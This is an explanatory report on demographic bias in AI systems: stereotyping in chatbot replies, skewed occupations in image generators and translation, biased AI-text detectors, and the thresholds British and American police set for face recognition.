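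Some patterns were too faint to see in any one chat. When GPT-4o judged which of two replies used simpler language, it chose the reply to the woman 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People might not notice this difference, because they often disagreed with GPT-4o about which reply was simpler.

The reliability of the other results also depends on how closely GPT-4o's judgements match people's. The correlation between them was 0.86 for gender stereotypes (1 would be perfect agreement), 0.67 for stereotypes about Black people and only 0.34 for those about Hispanic people. The low rates for gender are therefore more reassuring than the low rates for race. OpenAI was also testing its own products, using private chats that outsiders cannot check, although it published enough detail for others to run similar tests.

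Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when the user had typed it into the custom instructions profile. ChatGPT passes this profile to the model with a default instruction to ignore it unless it is relevant to the request. The researchers did not test whether this instruction caused the difference, but if it did, a few lines of hidden default text roughly halved the stereotype rate.

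Training with human feedback and similar methods cut gender stereotypes to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier level in the models OpenAI compared. Hofmann and colleagues found no such improvement for dialect. Developers can easily test names but may not think to test dialect.

OpenAI now runs a version of the name test on new models. In it, a user gives a name and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairy tale. The company chose more than 600 requests that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini, and describes them as about ten times as hard as normal use. It divides the resulting score by ten to estimate how often answers would differ harmfully between male and female names. In its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives these estimates:

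| Model | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% |

Newer models did not steadily improve, and the differences between GPT-5.5 and the others are small enough to be noise. The estimates are about ten times the 2024 limit of 0.1% for random chats, but this does not mean the models have become worse, because the requests are different and dividing by ten is only a rough correction. A test built from an old model's mistakes may also miss new ones.

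### Gender in care records and patients' messages

Some councils and hospitals use language models to summarise notes about the people in their care. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four models on the records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Each model summarised the original records and versions with the gender swapped. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) showed no gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma (2024) showed the most, including more than two models from 2019. Gemma's summaries of men's records focused more on physical and mental health problems and described them more directly, while its summaries of women's records more often played down their needs.

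Social workers use such records to decide how much help someone gets. If they relied on Gemma's summaries, a woman could receive less care than a man with an identical history. Rickman measured only the wording of the summaries, so the size of this effect on care decisions is unknown. But councils have a practical reason to run the same test before buying a model, since two models of similar age gave opposite results.

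Models also help to sort patients' messages by urgency. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of change to such messages, none of which altered the medical facts. Some changed the patient's gender, and others added things like typos. Together they represented six groups of vulnerable patients. In simulated chatbot conversations, these changes reduced the accuracy of four models by roughly 7%, according to Medical Economics, a trade magazine. The models' recommendations also differed between male and female patients.

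In follow-up work by the same team, changes in style and tone did not affect human clinicians' judgement, which suggests that the models were reacting to something irrelevant. However, these changes only approximate how real patients write. Writing in a second language involves more than a few typos, so the effect on actual messages could be larger or smaller.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews 16 studies of gender bias, 15 of which found it. This does not mean that 15 out of 16 models are biased, because the review includes some much older models and researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish. Studies also differ in what they count as bias. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters that described men as assertive and independent and women as warm and helpful. Another, cited by Eloundou and colleagues, had GPT-4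 write cover letters and found no significant difference in quality. The same model could produce both results, because two letters can be equally good and still rely on stereotypes.

Language models can also favour women. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 study of hypothetical decisions in which the odds of a favourable answer were about 34% higher for women than for men. If a man had a 50% chance of a favourable answer, a woman would have had about a 57% chance.

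### Suggestions that pull writing towards American norms

Unlike a chatbot, an autocomplete tool changes the user's own text. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects tied to their own culture, such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from a language model.

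The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles, in both what they wrote about and how they described it. They also saved the Americans more effort, so the Indian participants got less from the tool while giving up more of their own style. They could reject suggestions, but doing so takes attention, and having to keep correcting the tool makes it less useful.

The experiment shows that a default can influence people who are free to ignore it. It covered only short pieces of writing, so it does not show whether people who use such tools for years start to write differently when they are not using them.

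### When software takes simple English for a machine's

Some schools and universities use detectors to find essays written by AI. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every word had a 1 in 20 chance of coming next would have a perplexity of 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing has low perplexity, and the detector flags any text with a perplexity below a threshold. People writing in a second language also tend to choose common words and simple constructions, which makes their essays look more like machine-written text.

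Suppose perplexity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, and the average is 60 for native writers and 40 for non-native writers. A detector that flagged every essay with a perplexity below 30 would misclassify about 2% of the native writers' essays as AI-written and 25% of the non-native writers'. Lowering the threshold to 20 would cut these rates to 0.4% and 9%, but the detector would miss more AI-written essays.

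For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and other researchers at Stanford University tested seven AI-text detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test and on essays by American schoolchildren. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the non-native speakers' essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about the children's. They flagged far fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, so a student who had written an essay unaided could have avoided suspicion by having ChatGPT edit it.

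Later tests had different results. In 2024, researchers at Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, built their own detectors and tried them on a large sample of GRE essays. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, also reported no significant bias in it.

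These results do not refute the Stanford study, because they come from different detectors. Educational Testing Service trained its detectors on essays from the same exam, including plenty of non-native writing, so they did not have to rely on perplexity alone. Both organisations also had an interest in showing that detection can be fair. The later tests are good evidence that developers can avoid the bias, but a university using another detector cannot assume that its developer has done so. Even a rare error can be serious for the student, who may have no way to prove that they wrote the essay.

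### Whether small differences add up

Critics can fairly object that a single prompt is a poor model of a real conversation. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, models had to judge a stranger from one tweet, whereas a real employer would also have an application to read. Cues such as dialect might matter less alongside more relevant information. Researchers also tend to choose prompts that are likely to reveal bias. OpenAI's results support this objection, since stereotypes were rare in ordinary chats and much more common when users asked for stories.

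But single prompts can also understate harm. OpenAI replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next. A slight difference in the first answer could grow over the rest of the conversation, and the test would miss that growth. Because the test swapped only names, it would also miss any bias that depends on how people write. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 was less accurate for users described as having less education or weaker English.

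They respond to the charge that the effects are tiny by pointing out that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so biases that no individual notices could still reinforce stereotypes. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a chatbot knew the user's name in 15% of a billion chats, a net stereotype rate of 0.1% would affect 150,000 chats. Someone who had 1,000 chats in which the chatbot knew their name would have a 63% chance of getting at least one stereotyped reply because of it.

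How much those 150,000 replies matter depends on what people use them for. *HALF* (2025), a method for scoring models' fairness, gives bias in general-purpose chatbots a third of the weight it gives bias in the most serious uses, on the grounds that chatbot users can usually look elsewhere and understand the system's limits. That seems reasonable when the bias is a predictable heroine in a bedtime story, but less convincing for career or health advice, because users see only their own reply and cannot tell that someone with another name would have got a different one.

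A small bias does the most damage when it feeds into a decision with a cut-off. Suppose a council gives home care to the 20% of men with the highest scores for need, and applies the same cut-off to women with identical needs. If the summaries understate women's needs enough to lower their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, only about 17% of women would qualify. For every 1,000 women assessed, about 27 would miss out on care they should have had, and a social worker reading one summary at a time would not notice the bias.

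## Audits of what systems produce when the prompt leaves gender or race open

Researchers use output audits to measure which gender or race a system assigns to a person when the prompt doesn't specify one. They send the same neutral prompt many times, classify the people or words in the outputs, and compare the proportions with a reference such as labour statistics. This differs from a paired-prompt experiment, in which the researcher names the group in the prompt.

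Audits of AI translations and AI-generated pictures of people at work have mostly found more men than expected from the usual comparison figures. Some newer products instead show more women than expected, and changing the wording can reverse the result.

### How the reference changes the verdict

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 100 pictures of each of 20 occupations with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The newest version showed women in 55% of its pictures of teachers, a large improvement on the 17% to 24% in the three older versions. With 100 pictures, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the 55% result is compatible with equal shares of women and men. But 74% of US teachers are women, which is 19 points more than the newest version showed.

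*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 30 professions on four generators and found that the results differed significantly from an equal split between men and women in about 92% of the 120 combinations. An equal split is a sensible reference for people who want pictures that don't suggest a job belongs to one sex, but it is also a strict one. A generator that copied the US workforce exactly would also have failed this test for nurses, 87% of whom are women.

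Labour statistics are a suitable benchmark for people who want accurate images, but a generator that matched them would show women as 4% of mechanics, repeating the effects of whatever has kept women out of the trade. The statistics also have to describe the same job as the prompt. Women make up about 29% of US janitors and 89% of maids, so the right figure for "cleaner" depends on which job the word is taken to mean. For "scientist", the figure ranges from about 20% (physicists) to 75% (psychologists). The four versions showed women in 8% to 20% of pictures of cleaners and 1% to 18% of pictures of scientists, so they underrepresented women whichever of these figures is used.

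Comparing a model's pictures with its training data can show whether the model exaggerates imbalances in that data, but the result depends on which photos are counted. Suppose 30 of 100 training photos of engineers show women, and 20 of those 30 have the caption "female engineer". The other 80 photos have the caption "engineer", and only 10 of them (12.5%) show women. If the model showed women in 12.5% of its pictures for the prompt "engineer", it would match the photos with that caption, but compared with all 100 photos it would seem to have cut women's share by more than half.

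### Translation into languages that mark gender

Like Turkish, Hungarian has a single pronoun, "ő", for "he" and "she". English has singular "they", but a translation system that doesn't use it has to choose between "he" and "she". The choice is harder to avoid in Spanish or German, where the word for "doctor" also has masculine and feminine forms.

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used Google Translate in April 2018 to translate sentences such as "ő egy ápolónő" ("he or she is a nurse") into English, covering 1,019 job titles and 12 languages. The translations had a masculine pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a feminine one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%, and the rest had no identifiable pronoun. They compared the results with US labour statistics, reasoning that a translator learns from society and should reflect at most the inequality that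 exists there. Women's share in the US data was 41.3%, but only 17% of the gendered translations were feminine. Even for healthcare jobs, most of which women hold, masculine pronouns were twice as common as feminine ones.

The feminine share ranged from almost zero for Japanese to 34% for Finnish, and American statistics are a poor benchmark for translations from Finnish. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) therefore compared translations from Hungarian with the workforces of both the source and the target country, and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both sexes, though far more often against women. The translations were closer to people's perceptions of jobs than to the statistics.

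Some sentences make a person's gender clear, so a translation can be checked without an outside reference. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so translating "doctor" with a masculine form is a mistake. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) tested six systems on such sentences in eight target languages and found all six prone to these errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a newer language model, did much better on a similar test in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), which used German sentences balanced by gender and stereotype. Accuracy ranged from 37.0% to 95.8% across systems and languages, and GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate in every language pair. It also had the lowest average bias, although it leaned against stereotypes in Russian.

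Language models still tend to default to the masculine when the prompt doesn't indicate gender. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that Llama 2, a general model from Meta, and TowerBase, a translation model, chose the masculine form about 85% of the time. A version of TowerBase with extra training in following instructions chose the feminine about 25% of the time. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), every system tested preferred masculine forms when translating gender-neutral Basque job titles into languages that mark gender. The strength of that preference was only loosely related to the actual gender make-up of each occupation. Users can often get the right form from a newer model by stating the person's sex, but if they leave it out, the model will probably use the masculine.

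### Pictures of people at work

Early audits of image generators compared their output with the US workforce. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion make 100 faces for each of ten occupations. Their software classified every flight attendant, nurse and housekeeper as female, and 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% of real software developers in the United States.

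Most of the cooks the model generated were non-white and most of the chefs were white, even though white people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, so Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the model's output reflected ideas about prestige instead of merely exaggerating demographic statistics.

They also tried OpenAI's DALL·E, which had safeguards against such bias. It showed a range of people for occupations, but still drew a plainer, more worn house beside "an African man" than beside "an American man". In 2023, *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, extended this work to several generators and about 150 occupations. According to Gupta and Brown's summary, the images again showed mostly men and mostly white people.

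Gupta and Brown's own audit shows how little the next few versions of Stable Diffusion changed:

| Version | Pictures showing men | Women's share compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points too low |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points too low |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points too low |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points too low |

Women hold about half the jobs in these 20 occupations on average, so using equal shares as the baseline would give almost the same overall gaps. The XL version, one of the most widely adopted, had the strongest skew towards men. The newest version improved on average but got worse for pilots. It drew 98% of them as men, compared with 80% to 88% in the older versions. In reality, 91% of US pilots are men.

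Across ten occupations that the researchers classed as traditionally female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women were 22% of the social workers in version 2.1's pictures, although they make up 82% of the profession. Overproducing the most common type of worker cannot explain these results. The photos and captions that the models learned from may differ from the workforce, or the models may default to showing a man when the job does not strongly suggest a woman.

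Prompt wording also affects how often these systems depict men or women. Gupta and Brown's five phrasings that named a "cleaner" together produced men in 80% to 92% of the pictures, depending on the version. Bianchi and colleagues got only feminine-looking faces from the prompt "a person cleaning". *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found a similar effect in the commercial generator Midjourney, which produced men in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation and 65.7% when it described the role. That test made only one picture per occupation in each style, so it is weak evidence about any particular job.

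Gupta and Brown also made 100 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and 68.5% showed men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same occupations. The comparison is biased in GPT-image-1's favor because Gupta and Brown picked the five occupations on which the Stable Diffusion models had been most stereotyped. Almost any other generator would be likely to look better on those five.

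### When the prompt says only "a person"

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, also left occupation out of the prompts. He sent four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable, 400 times each, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the default settings except for a fixed picture size. The table gives the share of pictures that software classified as showing women.

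| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Pooling the two products' results would give 61.5% women, a seemingly mild imbalance that describes neither product. An audit that used only "someone" would have found that both favour women. Their racial default was much more consistent. The software classified 96% of the people as white, far above white people's share of the American population, let alone the world's. It classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

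### Labelling people who do not exist

An audit of generated pictures can only record how the figures look to a person or a program, usually with two genders and a handful of races to choose from, because nobody can ask the figures how they identify. Luccioni and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of real people, and these pictures do not show real people.

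Gupta and Brown checked their classifier by having one researcher label 50 pictures by eye. The researcher and the classifier agreed on 48. This check was small, but classifier errors are unlikely to explain the overall result. The four versions averaged 76.4% men, and to get that figure from an even split, the classifier would have had to mistake more than half of the women for men and no men for women. The researchers did not check the racial labels this way, so their finding that 59% of the people looked white is less certain.

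Classifiers can also introduce the bias that an audit is looking for. "Gender Shades" found that commercial products misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. If an auditor's software made errors at that rate, it would count 100 pictures of darker-skinned women as about 65 women and 35 men. A generator that started to draw more Black women could then seem to favour men. Measuring skin colour directly avoids racial labels but can also give misleading results. Balestri measured darker skin on the women in his pictures than on the men, and he attributes at least part of the difference to blush that the generators had added to the women's cheeks.

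Human ratings of bias do not always agree with automatic ones. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected people's judgements of bias in five image generators and found that the standard metrics only partly matched them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared the attractiveness of generated faces with that of real people in photographs. The difference shrank over three versions of Midjourney when software rated the faces, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale when people did.

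### Stories and résumés

Text is easier to classify, because a character's name usually indicates a gender. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models, at their default settings, to write the opening of a story about someone in each of 106 occupations. They made each request 75 times per model. Software that inferred gender from names agreed with hand labels in 98.8% of 3,000 sampled stories.

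Women were the main character in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only five. All ten models overrepresented women relative to both labour statistics and an equal split. But the order of occupations in every model's stories, from most female to most male, was closer to people's stereotypes of the jobs than to the actual workforce.

Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained the models with human feedback. GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But the two generations differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

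A system can also produce equal numbers of women and men but describe them differently. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Half were for female names and half for male names, which the researchers matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The differences were in the same direction when ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, so comparing the résumés with equal ages or with the actual workforce gives much the same result.

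The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each ten years of age added about 0.4 points more for men than for women. Older men scored highest overall, but young women scored higher than young men. The differences are small, though they could matter if an employer interviewed only the top-ranked applicants. People who supply their own dates and jobs would not lose a year of experience to the default. The risk is greater for people who ask for a draft and keep the invented details, or for companies that use generated résumés to test or train hiring software.

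### Assistants that speak as women

*I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 report from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, criticised Siri, Alexa and competing voice assistants for having female names and voices, either permanently or by default. The title is the reply Siri used to give when a user called it a "bitch".

UNESCO's report argued that an obedient female voice presents women as "docile, eager-to-please helpers", in the words of MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*. It also argued that polite answers to insults make sexist harassment seem normal, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019). Like Benjamin, UNESCO traced the default to who builds the products. It blamed the near absence of women from the technical teams, according to UN News' *Are robots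 sexist?*.

Anyone can check the default voice by switching on a new device, but its alleged effect on listeners needs a separate test. Researchers would have to randomly assign people a female, male or neutral voice and later measure how they treat women, preferably after months of use, since the alleged effect comes from repetition. UNESCO's argument is plausible, and a company can act on it at little cost, but it does not establish how much harm the default voice does.

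### From a skewed picture to a changed judgement

Audits of pictures also show what a system produces without showing whether it harms anyone, but researchers have begun to test for harm with experiments. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various jobs. Some first used Google to find a picture of someone in the job, while the others searched for unrelated things such as apples. In the first group, people who had picked a picture of a woman guessed an age 5.5 years lower than people who had picked one of a man.

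Participants chose their own pictures, so part of this difference may reflect what they already believed. The control group provides a partial check, because its members also gave lower ages for jobs they thought of as female. The gap was about 0.8 years wider among people who had searched for pictures of the jobs, which suggests a real effect, but one much smaller than 5.5 years.

Alvero and colleagues audited 27 image generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. By their main automated measure, the gap in attractiveness between white and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations in the generated pictures and 0.23 in photographs of real people. To test a decision closer to an actual loss, they then had 570 Americans judge job candidates with fixed written qualifications in a simulated hiring task. Some participants saw eight candidates with AI-generated faces, mixed in with 12 real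 candidates who were the same for everyone.

These participants advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% among participants who had seen only unedited real faces. They also rated the real candidates as less trustworthy. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

This is evidence that generated pictures can put real people at a disadvantage, but the researchers chose very attractive generated faces, rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. Ordinary output might have a weaker effect. The drop in interviews also combines all the real candidates, so it does not show that Black candidates or women lost more than others.

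## Police face recognition: what changed when the threshold changed

Unlike experiments such as the simulated hiring task, police face recognition affects real decisions about people's lives. A few times, police or their critics have recorded the effects of different thresholds. A stricter threshold can remove most false matches, but it also gives detectives fewer names to follow up. British police abandoned a stricter threshold within a month for that reason.

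### Amazon's default and the members of Congress

In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The ACLU searched for all 535 members of Congress in a collection of 25,000 mugshots and left the threshold at the default of 80%. Rekognition returned false matches for 28 members, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 5%. Eleven of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress. Rekognition therefore falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 white members. If race made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about 1.5% of the time.

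Amazon answered that 80% suited everyday uses and that police should set the threshold at 99%. It also suggested that the ACLU's mugshots might be a skewed sample. In its own test, Amazon searched for members of Congress among 850,000 faces from an academic collection and got no false matches at 99%. This test changed both the threshold and the collection, so it can't show how much each contributed to the result. Amazon also did not report how many true matches police would miss at 99%.

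The ACLU replied that Amazon had chosen the default and did not ask customers what they wanted the service for. The evidence that few people change their settings supports the ACLU. A sheriff's office in Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold at all and looked at the five closest matches. Amazon was right that 80% is too low for police work, which is a reason not to make it the default. In 2020, the company suspended police use of its face recognition. Its developer documentation still gave 80% as the default for face searches in 2025, with separate advice to use 99% for law enforcement.

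The confidence percentage that a face recognition system reports may mislead an officer. The Federation of American Scientists warns that it may not correspond to the true probability that the match is right.

### Searching 19 million custody images

British police look for unknown suspects in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, the photos police take of people they detain. An officer uploads a picture, often a still from a security camera, and software from the company Cognitec lists the most similar faces. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

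The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned those tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, which reported them in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers used 3,914 photos of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to search for them among about 180,000 real custody images, which were divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. Some searches measured how often the software found someone who was in the collection, and others measured how often it returned a face for someone who was not.

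The software gives each pair of faces a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the false positives at a threshold of 0.8 and the true matches that the software still found at 0.9.

| Group | FPIR at 0.8 | True matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the stricter threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, which removed that difference between groups. Miss rates still differed, and Black people were the most likely to be missed.

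The 5.5% false positive rate for Black people combines a rate of 0.4% for men with one of 9.9% for women, so women accounted for about 97% of the false positives among Black subjects. An official who saw only the results by ethnicity would have overestimated the risk for Black men more than tenfold and underestimated it for Black women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

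The ratios between ethnic groups are less certain than the existence of a gap. The test included 168 white people with about ten photos each, and 0.04% of their searches is less than one, so the white figure probably reflects a single false positive. A second false positive would have roughly halved the Black-to-white ratio, which is more than 100. Chance could not plausibly explain the whole difference between the 5.5% rate for Black people and the white rate.

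False match rates in the real database could be higher because it is about a hundred times the size of the test collection. Suppose it holds 300,000 images of Black women, ten times as many as the test did. If the comparisons were independent and false matches came only from the same group, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database would return someone else about 65% of the time (1 − (1 − 0.099)^10). The actual rate depends on how the software searches and on the threshold. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold to Wilding and Boffey for their Liberty Investigates and Guardian investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

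The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly affects someone whose custody image appears on the list, not the person in the crime-scene picture. That person may have no connection with the crime, and their image may not belong in the database. According to Computer Weekly, former biometrics commissioner Fraser Sampson estimated in 2023 that police were probably holding several million custody images unlawfully.

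### One month at a higher threshold

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024.

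According to council documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

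These figures count all possible matches, whether right or wrong. The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate of how many were right. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.9 and police pictures were as good as the test photos, so that the software still found 92% of true matches. If all 14 possible matches per 100 searches at that threshold were correct, about 15 searches would have had a true match to find. The other 41 of the original 56 possible matches would have been false, and the police would have lost about one genuine lead per 100 searches under the new threshold.

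But police pictures are often much worse than the test photos, and blur lowers the scores of true matches too. The higher threshold may have removed many genuine leads, as the forces said. They could have checked this by sampling the lost matches and counting how many had led to the right person. The number of leads alone cannot show whether the old threshold was better.

Supporters of the lower threshold can argue that a missed lead may leave a violent offender free, whereas an officer can discard a wrong face in a minute. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He added that wrong matches waste police time and harm the people identified. The strength of each argument depends largely on whether officers discard the wrong faces.

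Police could also drop the threshold and always list a fixed number of faces, as the Oregon sheriff's office did. The National Physical Laboratory found that a threshold widens the difference between groups on these lists. Without one, a search for a white man returns as many faces as a search for a Black woman. But this narrows the gap by making results worse for everyone, because every search for someone who isn't in the database then returns a full list of innocent people.

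The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard of it only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and police.

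### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office argues that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these checks, so its false positive rates measure how often the software shows an operator the wrong face, and only a small share of those errors should lead to an arrest.

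The size of the reduction is hard to predict. The Federation of American Scientists notes that face recognition is often more accurate than people are, and that its errors tend to occur in difficult cases, so a human reviewer may be unable to correct them. The search also makes the reviewer's task harder, because the software selects the few faces out of 19 million that most resemble the suspect, and a wrong face among them may look very like the right one.

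The Home Office also states that, at the setting police use, the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. This is consistent with the laboratory's results without a threshold, where the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but at 0.9 the software found the right person in only 91.9%. The 99% figure must therefore describe a lower setting, so the Home Office cannot claim it together with the absence of false positives at 0.9. The figure also comes from sharp photos of whole faces, so it probably overstates how often the software succeeds with pictures from crime scenes.

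The third part of the defence is a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that, in tests, the algorithm could search accurately at settings with no significant difference between demographic groups. The Home Office planned trials in early 2026 and expected the system to be in use that year.

A better algorithm gives police better thresholds to choose from, but they still have to choose a fair one and keep it. The Home Office plans to recommend settings based on the laboratory's evidence, but it leaves police free to consider changing the national settings later "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that found the old software's fairer threshold unhelpful could ask for a lower one again.

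### What inspectors found in 2026

The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine how forces used these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the old algorithm had not yet been replaced at the time of the inspection.

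The inspectors also found gaps in the human checks the Home Office relied on. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", and some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Other officers uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted.

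The inspectors described the most serious problem as rare, so these findings do not show that the checks usually fail. But the Home Office's case depends on officers treating every match as a lead, and an officer who believes a match is evidence may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. The police had reissued their training and guidance after the laboratory's report, so either they did not reach every officer or they were not enough.

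Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspection. At the 14% rate recorded under the higher threshold, about 41,000 would have done so. Unless the inspectors counted differently from the police chiefs, the share of searches that returned a possible match had risen since 2024.

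The inspectors noted that no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week earlier, the government had announced plans for such a law in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The law would set out specific powers and duties for police and create an independent body able to enforce standards.

### Two studies of live cameras in Essex

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watch list and alerts officers to possible matches. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. A false match affects a passer-by directly, because an officer may be only a few metres away.

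Essex Police began using live face recognition cameras in August 2024 and has made more than 120 arrests with them. It commissioned two studies of its software, from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge study came first, and the force paused its cameras when it read the results. The regulator, the ICO, made the pause public in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

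Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* gives the main results of the Cambridge study. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reports that the second study found no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) appears to describe the same test, but gives its conclusions for thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. The laboratory's figures in the table are for a threshold of 55.

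| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Conditions | Police vans at work in Chelmsford | Video from police deployments in 2022 |
| People on the watch list correctly identified | About half | 89% |
| Identified most often | Black participants | Black men (94%) |
| Difference between ethnic groups | Significant | Not significant |
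| People falsely matched | Six, four of them Black | Three, none of them white |

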